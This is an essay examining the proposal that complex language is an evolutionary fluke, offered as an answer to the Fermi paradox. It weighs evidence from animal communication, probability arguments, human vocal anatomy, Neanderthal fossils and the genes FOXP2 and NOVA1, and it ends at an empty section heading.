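# Complex language as an evolutionary fluke: a proposed solution to the Fermi paradox

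## The proposal and the puzzle it answers

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the apparent likelihood of alien civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised it over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in the summer of 1950. Alexander Cendrowski recounts in a 2017 review for the *Journal of Science Fiction* that Fermi and three colleagues had been joking about flying saucers and discussing the odds that anyone would find evidence of faster-than-light travel by 1960. After the conversation had moved on, Fermi suddenly asked, "Where is everybody?"

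The question is harder because the Galaxy is old as well as large. A civilization elsewhere could have arisen millions or even billions of years before ours, which would give it time to spread across the whole Galaxy even in slow spacecraft. The geologist Stephen Gillett made this case in a science fiction magazine in August 1984. According to a profile in Astronomy, his article hit Stephen Webb, then a young physics student, "with the force of a sledgehammer".

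Webb's book on the paradox listed fifty proposed answers in 2002, and the second edition, *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens … Where Is Everybody?* (Springer, 2015), has seventy-five. In the first ten, aliens are here or have been here. In the next forty, they exist, but nobody on Earth has yet seen or heard from them. Of the remaining twenty-five, the last is Webb's own and most are in a chapter called "They Don't Exist". That chapter includes Solution 71, "Language is Unique to Humans", the idea that complex language is a fluke of evolution. If so, the Galaxy could be full of life and still contain almost nobody able to build a radio telescope.

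### The argument in four premises

Webb sets the idea out informally, with a good many perhapses. Taken apart, it rests on four premises:

1. Of all the species that have lived on Earth (some 50 billion, by Webb's figure), only humans have language.
2. Humans came by it through a chance series of changes.
3. No species can signal or travel between the stars without language, or something equally powerful.
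4. What was improbable on Earth is improbable on other living planets too.

The argument needs all of them. Suppose dolphins turned out to have a language of their own. Evolution would then have produced language at least twice on one planet, and the silence of the sky would need some other cause, such as a shortage of creatures with hands. (A close human relative with language would matter much less, since both species could have inherited it from the same ancestor.)

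Webb argues that the parts of language came together by luck. He accepts that natural selection built the human capacity for language, but claims that several of the bodily changes behind speech spread because they were useful for something else. If evolution instead tended to push clever social animals towards language, the fact that only humans have it would mean little more than that they were first, and species on other planets would develop it in time.

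If technology does not require language, the rarity of language cannot explain the lack of alien signals, because technological species without language could be common in the Galaxy. And if Earth's odds do not apply to other planets, language could be common elsewhere even if it was a fluke here. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who popularised the search for alien signals, made a similar argument about intelligence. In a passage that the astronomer Charles Lineweaver quotes in *Paleontological Tests* (2007), Sagan says that aliens need not follow the route that led to humans, and that the selection pressure for intelligence may differ between worlds.

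That last point seems hard to settle at present. *Children of time*, a paper on the search for alien intelligence, treats the relevant quantity as a term in the Drake equation, the standard formula for estimating the number of communicating civilizations. The term is the fraction of biospheres in which animals give rise to at least one civilization-building species. Astronomers have measured the equation's astronomical terms, but estimates of the biological ones can only start from the history of life on Earth, which is a sample of one.

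The proposal also depends on how improbable language is. Webb cites an estimate, which he calls perhaps optimistic, of 100 billion habitable Earth-like planets in the Galaxy. If one in a thousand of them produces animals about as clever as apes, there are 100 million planets with such animals. If language then appears on one in a thousand of those, the Galaxy has produced 100,000 talking species, and the paradox remains. For humans to expect no other talking species, the chance of language on each planet with clever animals has to be below about one in 100 million. Language could be more likely than that if clever animals were much scarcer, but then their scarcity would explain part of the paradox. Webb answers arguments from big numbers by saying that nobody knows whether the number of planets is big enough, since an event can always be improbable enough to outweigh it. That is true, but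 it only shows that the proposal could be right.

### What counts as language

Communication here means any signal that changes its receiver's behaviour. Bacteria communicate, as Webb points out, and so do single cells. Language is much narrower. It is an open-ended system of shared symbols, with rules for combining them, that lets its users refer to absent, past, future and imaginary things.

Webb lists what humans can do with language. They can refer to abstract concepts, to objects around them, and to events that have happened, will happen or merely could. They combine small meaningful elements into larger ones. They memorise hundreds of thousands of concepts and attach them to particular patterns of sound, and a systematic grammar lets them express an unlimited number of meanings. Webb claims that no other animal, including the bonobo, the chimpanzee and the dolphin, has a system that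 does all of this, so an animal that can do only one or two of these things is not a counterexample.

Some terms from linguistics make the list more exact. Symbolic reference is the use of signals whose meaning rests on shared convention. Smoke indicates fire because fire causes it, and a drawing of a dog looks like a dog, but the word "dog" refers to dogs only because English speakers use it that way. Syntax is the set of rules for combining symbols into larger expressions. The meaning of the result usually depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are joined, a property linguists call compositionality. Recursion is the embedding of a phrase within a phrase, as in "the telescope", "the engineer who built the telescope", and "the city that hired the engineer who built the telescope". Grammar sets no limit on this embedding, so a speaker can form an unlimited number of sentences from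 a finite set of words and rules.

The honeybee's waggle dance illustrates these distinctions. A returning forager uses it to tell her hive mates where to find food that is out of sight, so the dance meets the criterion of referring to something absent. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, grant that it is symbolic in a minimal sense. But a bee cannot put one dance inside another, combine several into a larger message, or express "not there" or "only if it stays dry". The dance also leaves no record to revisit or revise.

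How unique humans look depends a good deal on where one draws the line between human abilities and their precursors in other animals. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) counts language among the usual marks of intelligence, along with tool use, problem solving and a theory of mind (the grasp that others have thoughts of their own). It quotes a comparative study that found no higher human ability without some precursor in other animals. Webb could accept that finding, because his argument needs complete language to be rare, not its precursors. But the argument also needs the last stretch from precursor to complete language to be the improbable part, and the fact that only humans have language is not enough to establish that.

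### Its neighbours in Webb's list

Solution 71 appears alongside similar proposals: that toolmaking species are rare (68), that high technology is not inevitable (69), that human-level intelligence is rare (70), that science is not inevitable (72) and that consciousness is not inevitable (73). These proposals are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most similar proposal concerns intelligence. In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver argues against the belief that evolution tends towards human-like intelligence. Frank Drake, who made the first radio search for alien signals in 1960, held a similar belief, on the grounds that brains have grown steadily more capable through the fossil record. Even if Drake was right about brains, the language proposal could still stand, because a planet might have many clever animals that never talk. The biologist Anna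 Dornhaus describes something close to such a planet in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*. She thinks that life elsewhere may well produce good problem-solvers that learn, use tools and predict what their social partners will do, without having minds like ours.

Toolmaking and language can each exist without the other. Crows make tools but do not talk, and a dolphin that could talk would still have trouble making tools. Consciousness is a separate question. Webb credits the novelist Peter Watts with the proposal that creatures could be highly intelligent without any inner experience.

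Science and language differ in how long a planet might have to wait for them. Webb himself rejects the idea that aliens fail to invent science. Humans took about 2,000 years to get from Greek science to modern science, but even 20,000 years would make no difference on a cosmic scale, and science had to appear only once before everyone could copy it. A human can teach a method to any other human, but no human has passed the full capacity for language to a chimpanzee, so on a planet where no animal has that capacity, it has to evolve.

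### Does technology need language?

Webb argues only briefly for this premise. He writes that creatures without language would "surely" be unable to build radio telescopes, however intelligent they were, and that language lets people think about their own thoughts, try out new patterns of thought and record the results. The claim is plausible, but it needs a fuller argument.

The better argument is based on cumulative culture, the process by which each generation starts from what the last one worked out. No single human could invent a radio telescope from nothing, because it requires metallurgy, electronics and a great deal of mathematics, nearly all of it developed by people the builders never met. The argument therefore depends on what language adds to the passing on of skills.

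Part of the answer is teaching. An apprentice can learn to chip a stone by watching, because all the important steps are visible. Watching helps much less with understanding a voltage, a proof, or why the last receiver failed. Another part is planning. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry, quoted by Prokopenko and colleagues, gives the example of early humans who found a large carcass. They had to tell others who had not seen it what it was and how far away it was, recruit them, and then work together at a dangerous job. Prokopenko and colleagues also draw on work by Barron and colleagues, who treat utterances as instructions as well as messages. A group that can issue instructions can divide up a task too complex for any one member to hold in mind. The third part is keeping records, which preserve knowledge after the people who had it die.

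Genes can also store elaborate building instructions. Webb mentions in a note that termites build structures with gardens, ventilation and temperature control. But genetic instructions change only as fast as genes do. If words were innate, Webb points out, astronomers could not have used "pulsar" until it had entered the gene pool. A lineage might conceivably evolve an instinct for building a fixed kind of machine, but it could not run a research programme by instinct.

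In *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, the historian of ideas David Dunér proposes another, more abstract candidate. He argues that the cognitive ability indispensable for communication and technology to emerge on a planet is intersubjectivity, the sharing of thoughts and experiences between minds. This seems to be a prerequisite for language rather than a substitute for it, since two creatures with no shared understanding could hardly agree on what a symbol means. If Dunér is right, the hard part may come before language.

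Language does not require speech. Deaf communities have full languages made of gestures, and Webb notes that hearing children of deaf parents learn sign language if they are exposed to it at the right age. An alien language could use colour, electric fields or smell.

Prokopenko and colleagues offer the most careful version of the premise, because they do not tie it to any one species. On their account, the combination of two functions matters, whether humans, dolphins or extraterrestrials perform them. One is durable external memory for symbols, meaning storage outside any individual brain. The other is the recursive handling of symbols, which lets users build new expressions out of old ones without limit. The memory does not have to be written. Many complex societies kept extensive legal, historical and cosmological knowledge by oral tradition, through teaching, ritual and storytelling,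 and writing later reduced the errors.

Put this way, the premise is hard to dispute, but it weakens the case that language is improbable. Webb allows that "some equally sophisticated method of communication" would do in place of speech, yet the accidents he lists in support of his luck premise are mostly accidents of speech, such as the low position of the human larynx. If smell or gesture would serve just as well, the odds against a human throat don't matter. For the proposal to work, it must be improbable that any system with those two functions evolves. Defining language more broadly makes it safer to say that technology depends on it, but also gives evolution more ways to produce it.

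### Where the idea came from, and what Webb makes of it

Webb names no inventor for Solution 71. On the relevance of human linguistic ability to the paradox, his notes cite a 1988 article by E. C. Olson, "N and the rise of cognitive intelligence on Earth", in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*. N is the Drake equation's symbol for the number of communicating civilizations. A related idea appears in *Evolution of Man and Its Implications for General Principles*, a paper from a NASA conference on life in the universe. It distinguishes "cognition" from intelligence and suggests that intelligent animals may evolve on other planets by routes like those on Earth, while cognition may be quite rare. The language proposal has the same form, but "cognition" is a vaguer term than "language".

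Webb believes that humans are alone. In his conclusion he sides with his biologist friends, who tend to find alien intelligence implausible, against the physicists and astronomers who point to the number of planets. Solution 71 is at most a small part of his reason. His closing argument is that many conditions have to be met. Life has to start, and its planet has to stay habitable for billions of years. Complex organisms have to appear, then high intelligence, self-awareness, toolmaking, language, social life, and finally science and mathematics. He gives language only one sentence, and it asks for a language "we're capable of understanding", which aliens would need to converse with humans but not to build a transmitter.

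Webb (2018) kept to the general view in a later TED talk, *Where are all the aliens?*, in which he takes the silence of the universe as a sign that humans got lucky. The luck again lies in passing several barriers, which Laughing Squid's *Cosmologist Stephen Webb Addresses the Age Old Question* lists as a habitable world with flowing water, the origin of life, technological advancement and the ability to communicate.

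## Evidence from animal communication

Webb defends his first premise, that only humans have language, by warning against reading words into the noises animals make. His main example is the alarm calls of ground squirrels.

### Webb's squirrels

Some ground squirrels in open country have two main predators, badgers and hawks. A squirrel that sees a badger chatters and stands upright at the mouth of its burrow. The badger has then lost the advantage of surprise and does better to leave. A squirrel that sees a hawk gives a high-pitched whistle and runs for the nearest cover. Other squirrels respond appropriately to each call, so the calls could be taken to mean "badger" and "hawk".

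Webb argues that squirrels' alarm calls can't carry information. If they did, a squirrel that listened to its neighbours' warnings but never gave any would be safer than the rest. It would leave more offspring, and eventually the whole colony would be silent. Since squirrels still call, Webb concludes that calling must protect the caller. Hawks have trouble locating a high-pitched whistle, and a squirrel running in a crowd is harder to single out than one running alone. On this account, the whistle works by making other squirrels run, without conveying a message to them.

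The biologist Paul Sherman had tested explanations of this kind decades earlier, on Belding's ground squirrels in the Sierra Nevada of California. He studied a marked population, so he knew each animal's age and maternal relatives. *Nepotism and the Evolution of Alarm Calls* (Sherman, 1977) describes 102 encounters with badgers, weasels, coyotes and other ground predators. Calling was dangerous, because predators stalked or chased 13% of the callers but only 5% of the squirrels that kept quiet. Females did most of the calling. At least one squirrel called in 40 of the 47 encounters where only females were present, compared with 4 of the 22 where only males were present.

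Kinship explains the difference. Young males move away, but daughters settle near their mothers, so a female usually has family within earshot. Breeding females with a living daughter or granddaughter, but no other living relatives, called on 18 of 27 occasions. Those with no known living relatives called on 5 of 24. A gene for calling can spread even if calling sometimes gets the caller killed, as long as the calls save enough relatives who carry the same gene. This process, called kin selection, resolves Webb's paradox. Webb writes that a squirrel doesn't care what happens to its acquaintances, which may be true, but the argument works only if the squirrel doesn't care what happens to its daughters either.

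Webb's account of the hawk whistle has better support. *Alarm calls of Belding's ground squirrels to aerial predators* (Sherman, 1985) draws on 664 interactions between squirrels and hawks, most of which Sherman staged by flying trained hawks over the meadow. In natural attacks, wild birds of prey caught 1 of the 42 squirrels that whistled and 11 of the 39 that did not. Males whistled as often as females, and having relatives nearby made no difference. The whistle seems to protect the caller, much as Webb proposes.

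But whether a call carries information does not depend on who benefits from it. On 11 occasions in the earlier study, a squirrel in a dip in the ground probably could not see the approaching predator. On 8 of these, it sat up and faced the same way as a calling squirrel. When no squirrel was calling, only 1 of 9 did so. The listeners were getting information about the predator, although some may have come from the caller's posture.

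Sherman's data give better reasons to deny that the calls are words. The calls depend more on urgency than on the type of predator. Of the 14 whistles at ground predators, 12 came from squirrels being closely chased, and most of the trills at hawks came when the bird was perched or walking. The squirrels also rarely passed warnings on. About 47% of those with a clear view of a hawk whistled, compared with 9% of those that could hear the whistles but not see the bird. Although the sample is small, females with living relatives seem to have called about as readily when those relatives were absent. Webb is therefore right that the squirrels are not talking, but his evolutionary argument does not show it.

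### Combined calls in apes and birds

Other animals pose a more serious challenge to the premise because they seem to combine calls into larger messages. Researchers distinguish two kinds of compositionality. In the trivial kind, the meaning of the whole is the sum of its parts, so a "tall dancer" is both tall and a dancer. In the nontrivial kind, one part modifies the other, so a "bad dancer" is bad at dancing but not necessarily a bad person.

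Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for both trivial and nontrivial compositionality in wild bonobos. Their data cover 735 observations of single calls and two-call combinations from 30 animals. For each observation, they noted which of 336 features of the situation were present, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They then used a statistical technique to map the calls so that those from similar situations lay close together. If a combination lay somewhere that its two parts did not predict, that suggested a new meaning. For example, one combination joins a high hoot, which they interpret as a request for attention, to a low hoot, which they take to express excitement, and the pair seems to signal distress. They identified four compositional combinations, three of which appeared to be nontrivial.

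The statistics may not support this. Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, ran the same analysis on random data in which calls had no connection with situations. A sound test should find a significant result in about 5% of such simulations, but this analysis found at least one in 34.5% of them, and in 84.3% when the simulations kept the original pattern of missing values. In a different test, they shuffled the call labels in the real data 10,000 times. About 26% of the shuffled versions separated the call types at least as well as the true labels did, so the original pattern could easily be due to chance.

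That is a strong objection to the published evidence, but it doesn't show that bonobos lack compositionality. The new test addresses the broader question of whether the call types differ at all in the situations where they occur. Some combinations appear only five times in the data, and many of the 336 features may have nothing to do with meaning, so the test could have missed a real but modest effect. For now, the bonobo result is best treated as unproven.

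Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, raises the more general difficulty that a combined call might be a single memorised signal whose meaning happens to resemble that of its parts, or two separate messages in quick succession. In humans, new phrases rule out memorisation, because someone who knows what "bad dancer" and "mopper" mean will understand "bad mopper" without having heard it before. Klinedinst finds no general rule linking the meanings across the bonobo combinations. He has similar doubts about a chimpanzee study, which describes two ways the parts might determine the whole but finds only one combination that clearly fits each.

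Birds allow a better test, because researchers can play them combinations they have never heard. Japanese tits have an alert call, ABC, and another, D, that summons other birds. Together, the two calls make the birds mob a predator. Researchers replaced D with the equivalent call of the willow tit, a species that lives alongside Japanese tits, and the birds still responded as they do to their own mobbing call. This seems to show that they were applying a rule. But Klinedinst points out that European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of American chickadees, which they could never have met. The Japanese tits might likewise have an inborn response to the willow tit's call. He suggests repeating the experiment with tits that have never lived near willow tits.

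The southern pied babbler, a group-living African bird, has a similar system. Babblers give an alert call to sudden but minor threats and a recruitment call to bring companions to a feeding site, and they combine the two when they need help to mob a predator on the ground, according to the review *Compositionality in animals and humans*. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that birds approach faster when they hear the combined call than when they hear the recruitment call alone, even though they often ignore the alert call by itself.

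*Seeds of language-like generativity in bird call combinations* (Engesser, Ridley and colleagues, 2024) combined long-term records of these babblers with playback experiments. The birds produce their combinations in a highly fixed form, but they could make sense of altered and entirely new ones. Fledglings responded differently from adults, which suggests that the skill develops with experience. The responses to new combinations are the kind of evidence Klinedinst asks for, and they make simple memorisation less likely. They don't rule out the other possibility, that a bird hearing "danger" and then "come here" could work out that there is something to mob without using grammar. The babblers also don't use their skill to say new things, since the novel combinations came from the experimenters.

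Learning is another feature that birds share with humans. BirdLife Australia's *New research reveals young Western Magpies learn ‘sentences’ like human toddlers* (2026) reports University of Western Australia research in which young magpies learned structured call sequences from other birds, and describes this as the first evidence of learned syntax outside humans. The word "sentences" overstates that finding, because syntax does not require compositionality. A bird can learn to put sounds in a particular order without the order changing what they mean.

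### Whale song and the honeybee dance

Humpback whales also learn their songs from one another. In *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, Arnon, Kirby and colleagues (2025) analysed eight years of humpback recordings with a method based on how infants find words in speech. Infants notice which sounds usually follow each other and treat an unlikely transition as a possible word boundary. When the researchers divided the whale songs in this way, the pieces had a frequency distribution like that of words in human languages, with a few very common items and many rare ones. They attribute the pattern to cultural transmission, since a system with this structure is easier to learn. The analysis concerns the form of the songs and does not show that any of the pieces has a meaning.

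The honeybee's waggle dance is almost the opposite case, with little structure but a clear meaning. The angle of the dance gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the length of the waggling run gives the distance. The dance is an exception to Szathmáry's view, cited by Prokopenko and colleagues, that animal signals are mostly about the caller and its immediate situation.

The honeybee's waggle dance is still a borderline case of language, since it allows neither embedding nor negation. It also resembles the flight in miniature, so its meaning does not depend wholly on convention. The ability to refer to distant things can evidently evolve in an animal with a small brain without the rest of language following.

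None of these animals has the open-ended system that the premise is about. Simon Townsend, one of the bonobo researchers, agrees. In Smithsonian Magazine's *There Might Be Something Human in the Way Bonobos Communicate*, he says that his team would never claim that bonobos have language, only that some of its features seem to be present. The premise therefore survives, at least among living species. (Whether Neanderthals could speak is a question for the fossil record.)

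### Is the last part the hard one?

These findings can be read as evidence for or against the idea that language is a fluke. If the parts of language have evolved repeatedly in separate lineages, the complete system looks less like an accident, since evolution would only have to combine traits it produces anyway. But if many lineages have come close to language and only one has developed it, the last part to evolve may be the improbable one.

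The first reading depends on how many of the cases are independent. The ape evidence adds little to the count. The University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* (2025) suggests that humans and bonobos inherited compositionality from an ancestor that lived at least 7 million years ago, in which case it evolved only once in that lineage. Tits, babblers and magpies are all songbirds, so they may not represent three separate origins either. But birds and humans last shared an ancestor about 310 million years ago, and the ability to combine calls probably doesn't go back that far. Townsend expects nontrivial compositionality to turn up in more species, but Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* reports that he doubts it will be extensive outside the primates.

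Webb also objects to arguments from repeated evolution because species that evolve a similar trait separately still share billions of years of earlier history, and therefore many of the same genes. Eyes have evolved many times, yet a mouse gene can control the development of a fly's eye. He prefers to call such cases parallel evolution, and thinks they are weak evidence about planets where life began separately. This seems right, but animals on another planet would presumably share a genetic inheritance of their own, and nobody knows whether it would make language easier or harder to evolve.

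Lineweaver's warning about trends in evolution points to a weakness in the second reading too. If biologists pick the most extreme feature of one species and trace it back through that species' ancestors, they will always find a trend towards it. Webb imagines elephants plotting nose length relative to body length and finding that evolution had been building up to the trunk, though their graph would show nothing general about life. To find a real tendency towards language, biologists would have to look at other lineages after they separated from ours, including all those in which communication stayed simple or became simpler.

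A sequence that runs from bees through birds and bonobos to humans ranks animals by a human trait, and makes the others look like failed attempts at language. The waggle dance is a good way for bees to find flowers, and there is no obvious reason why selection should have taken it any further. Bees' lack of language may therefore not be evidence of a failed attempt.

Great apes are better evidence that the last part is hard. They are clever, social and closely related to us, and at least one of them can go beyond what apes do in the wild. Kanzi, a captive bonobo trained to understand English, could tell the difference between putting oil in a tomato and putting a tomato in oil. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* notes that he was sensitive to word order but seemed to struggle with hierarchical structure, in which phrases sit inside other phrases. This is consistent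 with *Multi-level combinatoriality in magpie non-song vocalizations*, which reports animal analogues for several traits once thought unique to humans but describes the evolutionary history of open-ended combination as much less clear. If any part is hard, it is probably open-ended combination. The mathematical models address why lineages might stall before reaching it.

### What one species in 50 billion shows

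Even if language is as rare among species as Webb's figure of 50 billion suggests, it could still have evolved on many planets. Webb does not make the calculation, but suppose that each species has a one in 50 billion chance of developing language. A planet with 50 billion species would then produce one species with language on average. The probability that it would produce none is (1 − 1/50 billion)^(50 billion), or about 37%, so about 63% of such planets would have at least one. If the Galaxy had 100 billion of these planets, language would have evolved on about 63 billion of them.

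The number of species hardly affects this result. If only ten lineages ever had a real chance and one succeeded, each lineage's estimated chance would be one in ten, and 65% of similar planets would have language. Dornhaus makes the related point that the success rate for human-like intelligence is 100% if the Earth as a whole counts as one trial, but about one in 10 million if every living species counts as one.

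The number of species is a poor measure of how many independent chances language had to evolve. Related species inherit similar bodies and habits from their common ancestors, so a thousand beetle species without language are not a thousand separate failures. Bacteria and plants presumably had no chance of evolving it. Dornhaus suggests counting only lineages distinct enough to have had independent chances, but nobody knows how many there were. A species that evolves language and takes over its planet could also prevent any other from doing the same.

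A more fundamental problem with estimating the chance from Earth is an observer selection effect. Only a species with language can ask how often language evolves, so any species that asks will find at least one example on its own planet. This would be true whether language evolved on most planets with life or on one in a trillion. Its evolution on Earth therefore cannot rule out a probability far below 63%, but it also gives no reason to think the probability is low.

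The absence of a second talking species is slightly more informative. If planets like Earth produced one independent origin of language on average, about 58% of those with at least one origin would have exactly one. If the average were three, about 16% would, and if language were extremely rare, almost 100% would. Finding only one on Earth is therefore evidence against the idea that language evolves easily, but it barely distinguishes a planet where language is fairly likely from one where it is almost impossible. It is even weaker evidence if the first talking species tends to prevent others from developing language.

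The proposal can explain the Fermi paradox by itself only if the probability of language evolving is very low. Assuming Webb's figure of 100 billion habitable planets, and that every step except language is certain, the chance of language must be below about one in 100 billion per planet for the expected number of other talking species to be less than one. At that level, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one elsewhere in the Galaxy. To be 90% sure that there are none, the chance would have to be about one in a trillion per planet. Divided among 50 billion species, a chance of one in 100 billion per planet is one in 5 billion trillion per species, which is 100 billion times smaller than the chance suggested by Webb's count.

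If instead the origin of life, complex cells and intelligent animals together reduce the number of candidate planets by a factor of 100,000, to a million, then a chance below one in a million of language evolving on each one is enough.

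## Evidence from human anatomy, fossils and genes

The number of species without language is a poor guide to how likely language is to evolve, so the case that it is very unlikely has to rest on how language evolved in humans. Webb's second premise is that language required luck to evolve. He points to changes in the diaphragm, larynx, lips, nasal passages, mouth and tongue. Articulate speech needs all of these changes, but each spread because it brought some other immediate benefit. Webb suggests that if evolution ran again, humans might never talk.

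Webb's main example is the larynx, or voice box. In adult humans it sits low in the throat, which gives the tongue room to produce many different vowels. This position also means that food and drink have to pass over the windpipe, so people sometimes choke to death. Webb also writes that no creature living more than 100,000 years ago could have made modern speech sounds, though he allows that language might have begun earlier with a smaller range of sounds.

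### The low larynx

Much of the anatomical argument comes from Philip Lieberman, a speech scientist at Brown University. In 1969 he and his colleagues took a cast of a dead monkey's vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips. They estimated how the tract could move, partly by manipulating an anaesthetised monkey, and calculated that it could produce only a small range of vowels.

In 2016 a team that included Tecumseh Fitch, a former student of Lieberman's, repeated the exercise with living animals. They made X-ray videos of macaques cooing, grunting, smacking their lips and eating, then modelled the sounds the vocal tract could make in 99 of the video frames. According to The New York Times (2016), the model produced the vowels in "bit", "bet", "bat", "but" and "bought", and human listeners could usually tell them apart. Five is also the most common number of vowels in human languages.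 Fitch, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Response to Lieberman on "Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready"*, put the macaque's range at eight times the 1969 estimate and concluded that changes in vocal anatomy were neither necessary nor sufficient for spoken language to evolve. They argued that macaques lack the brain circuits to control the vocal tract they have.

*Comment on "Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready"* (Lieberman, 2017) replied that macaques could produce monkey speech, but not the full range of human speech. The model never produced the vowel in "see", which Lieberman thinks is especially useful because it helps a listener adjust to the size of the speaker's vocal tract. Fitch and his colleagues answer that other vowels carry the same information. They also point out that they recorded only what the monkeys happened to do, so their data cannot show what a monkey's throat is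 unable to do. The speech scientist Anna Barney found their evidence persuasive but called the monkeys "vowel-ready, not speech-ready", since speech also needs consonants. Science News' *Monkeys have vocal tools, but not brains, to talk like humans* reports that macaques also seem able to produce at least some consonants.

Baboons provide a second test. *Evidence of a Vocalic Proto-System in the Baboon* (Boë and colleagues, 2017) analyses recorded calls and dissected baboon tongues. It reports that the calls have resonances like those of five human vowels, even though a baboon's larynx is high. *Which way to the dawn of speech?*, a 2019 review by Boë and colleagues, uses results like these to reject the theory that speech could not evolve until the larynx was low. The review somewhat overstates Lieberman's position, because he had granted chimpanzees several usable vowels as early as 1972.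 There is also some doubt about how baboons make these sounds. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (Ekström, Gärdenfors and colleagues, 2025) argues that a baboon's flat tongue cannot make the movements humans use.

Both sides therefore accept that a high larynx allows some speech, but they disagree about how much the human arrangement improves it. Their agreement is enough to weaken Webb's argument, because a species with five indistinct vowels could still have a large vocabulary and speak well enough to explain how a receiver works.

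The choking risk is also awkward for Webb. A dangerous change spreads only if its benefit outweighs the danger. If the benefit was clearer speech, as Lieberman thought, then human ancestors were already talking and selection improved their throats for that purpose, so luck had little to do with it. Alternatively, the larynx may have moved down for a reason unrelated to speech. Fitch (2012), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, points out that some deer, several gazelles and all the big cats also have a permanently low larynx, which may help them by deepening their voices and making them sound bigger. But if that is also why the human larynx moved down, the change has evolved several times on Earth, and Webb can hardly count it as a rare accident.

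Ekström and colleagues further support the idea that the human vocal tract changed for reasons other than speech. In the fossil record, smaller jaws and chewing muscles appear at about the same time as stone tools, processed food and eventually cooking. Once hands and tools did some of the work of chewing, the benefits of a heavy jaw no longer outweighed its drawbacks, and a flatter face changed the shape of the mouth. They describe human ancestors as "pre-adapted" for speech, much as Webb would.

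However, their account also links the changes to one another. Suppose speech needed five changes, each with a one in ten chance. If they were independent, the chance of getting all five would be one in 100,000. If the first made each of the others 80% likely, the chance would be about one in 24. Webb lists the changes as if they were separate strokes of luck, but most of them may have been likely in a species that had taken up tools and cooking.

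### Neanderthal throats

Soft tissue rarely fossilises, so most of the direct evidence comes from the hyoid, a small bone that anchors the tongue and supports the larynx. In 1983 archaeologists in Kebara Cave, Israel, excavated the skeleton of a Neanderthal man who died about 60,000 years ago. His hyoid looks almost exactly like a modern one. A similar shape does not prove a similar use, so D'Anastasio, Wroe and colleagues (2013) examined the bone's internal structure in *Micro-Biomechanics of the Kebara 2 Hyoid and Its Implications for Speech*. Bone remodels itself in response to regular muscle forces, so its internal structure partly reflects how it was used.

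D'Anastasio and colleagues scanned the Neanderthal hyoid from Kebara and those of three modern men, built a computer model of each from about 1.5 million small elements, and applied the same muscle forces to all four. The average stress in the Neanderthal bone was 6.3 megapascals, compared with 6.4, 8.9 and 10.8 in the modern ones, so it differed less from the closest modern bone than the modern bones did from each other. They conclude that the Neanderthal used the bone in very similar ways, which is consistent with speech but does not prove it. The sample was small. It also included no apes, so the study cannot show how much a non-speaker's hyoid would differ under the same forces.

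The hyoid bone also doesn't show where the larynx sat. Ekström and Edlund (2023), in *Evolution of the human tongue and emergence of speech biomechanics*, note that the human hyoid keeps the same shape from infancy to adulthood, while the larynx moves down the throat. Lieberman thought that Neanderthals had long mouths and short necks, so a vocal tract of modern proportions would have put the larynx inside the chest. *The vocal tract as a time machine* dismisses such arguments, saying that claims about Neanderthals' missing vowels "did not age well". Even if Neanderthals did have a high larynx, *The cost of language* (2025) points out that children do too and can still talk.

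Other fossils date the changes earlier. Two hyoids from Atapuerca in Spain, about 530,000 years old, already have the modern shape. An *Australopithecus* hyoid from Ethiopia, about 3.3 million years old, has the hollow bulge found in chimpanzees, which is associated with air sacs attached to the larynx. Fitch and colleagues regard the loss of these sacs as the clearest sign that vocal anatomy changed during human evolution, and simulations suggest that losing them made speech sounds more stable. Neanderthals also had a wider spinal canal in the chest than earlier human relatives. The wider canal may have carried more of the nerves that control breathing, and it is the fossil evidence most relevant to Webb's point about the diaphragm.

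Webb's date can be defended only as a date for the full set of modern vowels, which may be less than 100,000 years old. Lieberman puts their age at about 75,000 years, but either figure would date a way of pronouncing words rather than language itself.

### FOXP2 and NOVA1

For a while, geneticists seemed to have found the accident that made language possible, a recent mutation in a gene called FOXP2. About half the members of a British family known as KE, across three generations, have severe trouble with speech and grammar. In 2001 researchers traced the disorder to a change in one letter of FOXP2, whose protein regulates the activity of other genes. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee's at only two amino acids, according to the review *FOXP2* (2013), and selection probably favoured both changes. A 2002 analysis of human DNA estimated that the human version spread within the last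 200,000 years.

Later studies have weakened the evidence. Neanderthals had the same two changes, and one of them also evolved independently in some carnivores and bats. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined genomes from a wider range of populations and found no sign of recent selection on FOXP2. They traced the earlier result to the mix of people in the original sample. Ordinary differences in the gene also do not seem to explain why some people are better with language than others. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* reports no link between language ability and 13 common variants tested in 812 people.

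FOXP2 probably still matters. When researchers gave mice the two human changes to the gene, the animals' learning and brain cells changed. Nearly all living humans also have a variant affecting the gene's regulation that Neanderthals lacked. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* raises the possibility that many such changes, each with a slight effect, together account for language. The KE family shows that one mutation can damage language, but one mutation can damage most complex abilities, so this is no reason to think that one mutation created language.

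NOVA1 is a newer candidate. Its protein helps nerve cells edit the RNA copies of their genes, and nearly all living humans have a version that differs by one amino acid from the one in Neanderthals and other mammals. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) bred mice with the human version. The pups called differently when separated from their mothers, and adult males called differently to females. The change also altered how the mice's brains edited RNA from genes involved in vocalisation.

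Because Neanderthals lacked this mutation, it fits a recent origin of language better than the FOXP2 changes do. Mice with the human gene make different squeaks, which connects the gene with vocal behaviour and makes it a plausible contributor to speech, but the experiment provides no evidence about grammar.

### How old is language?

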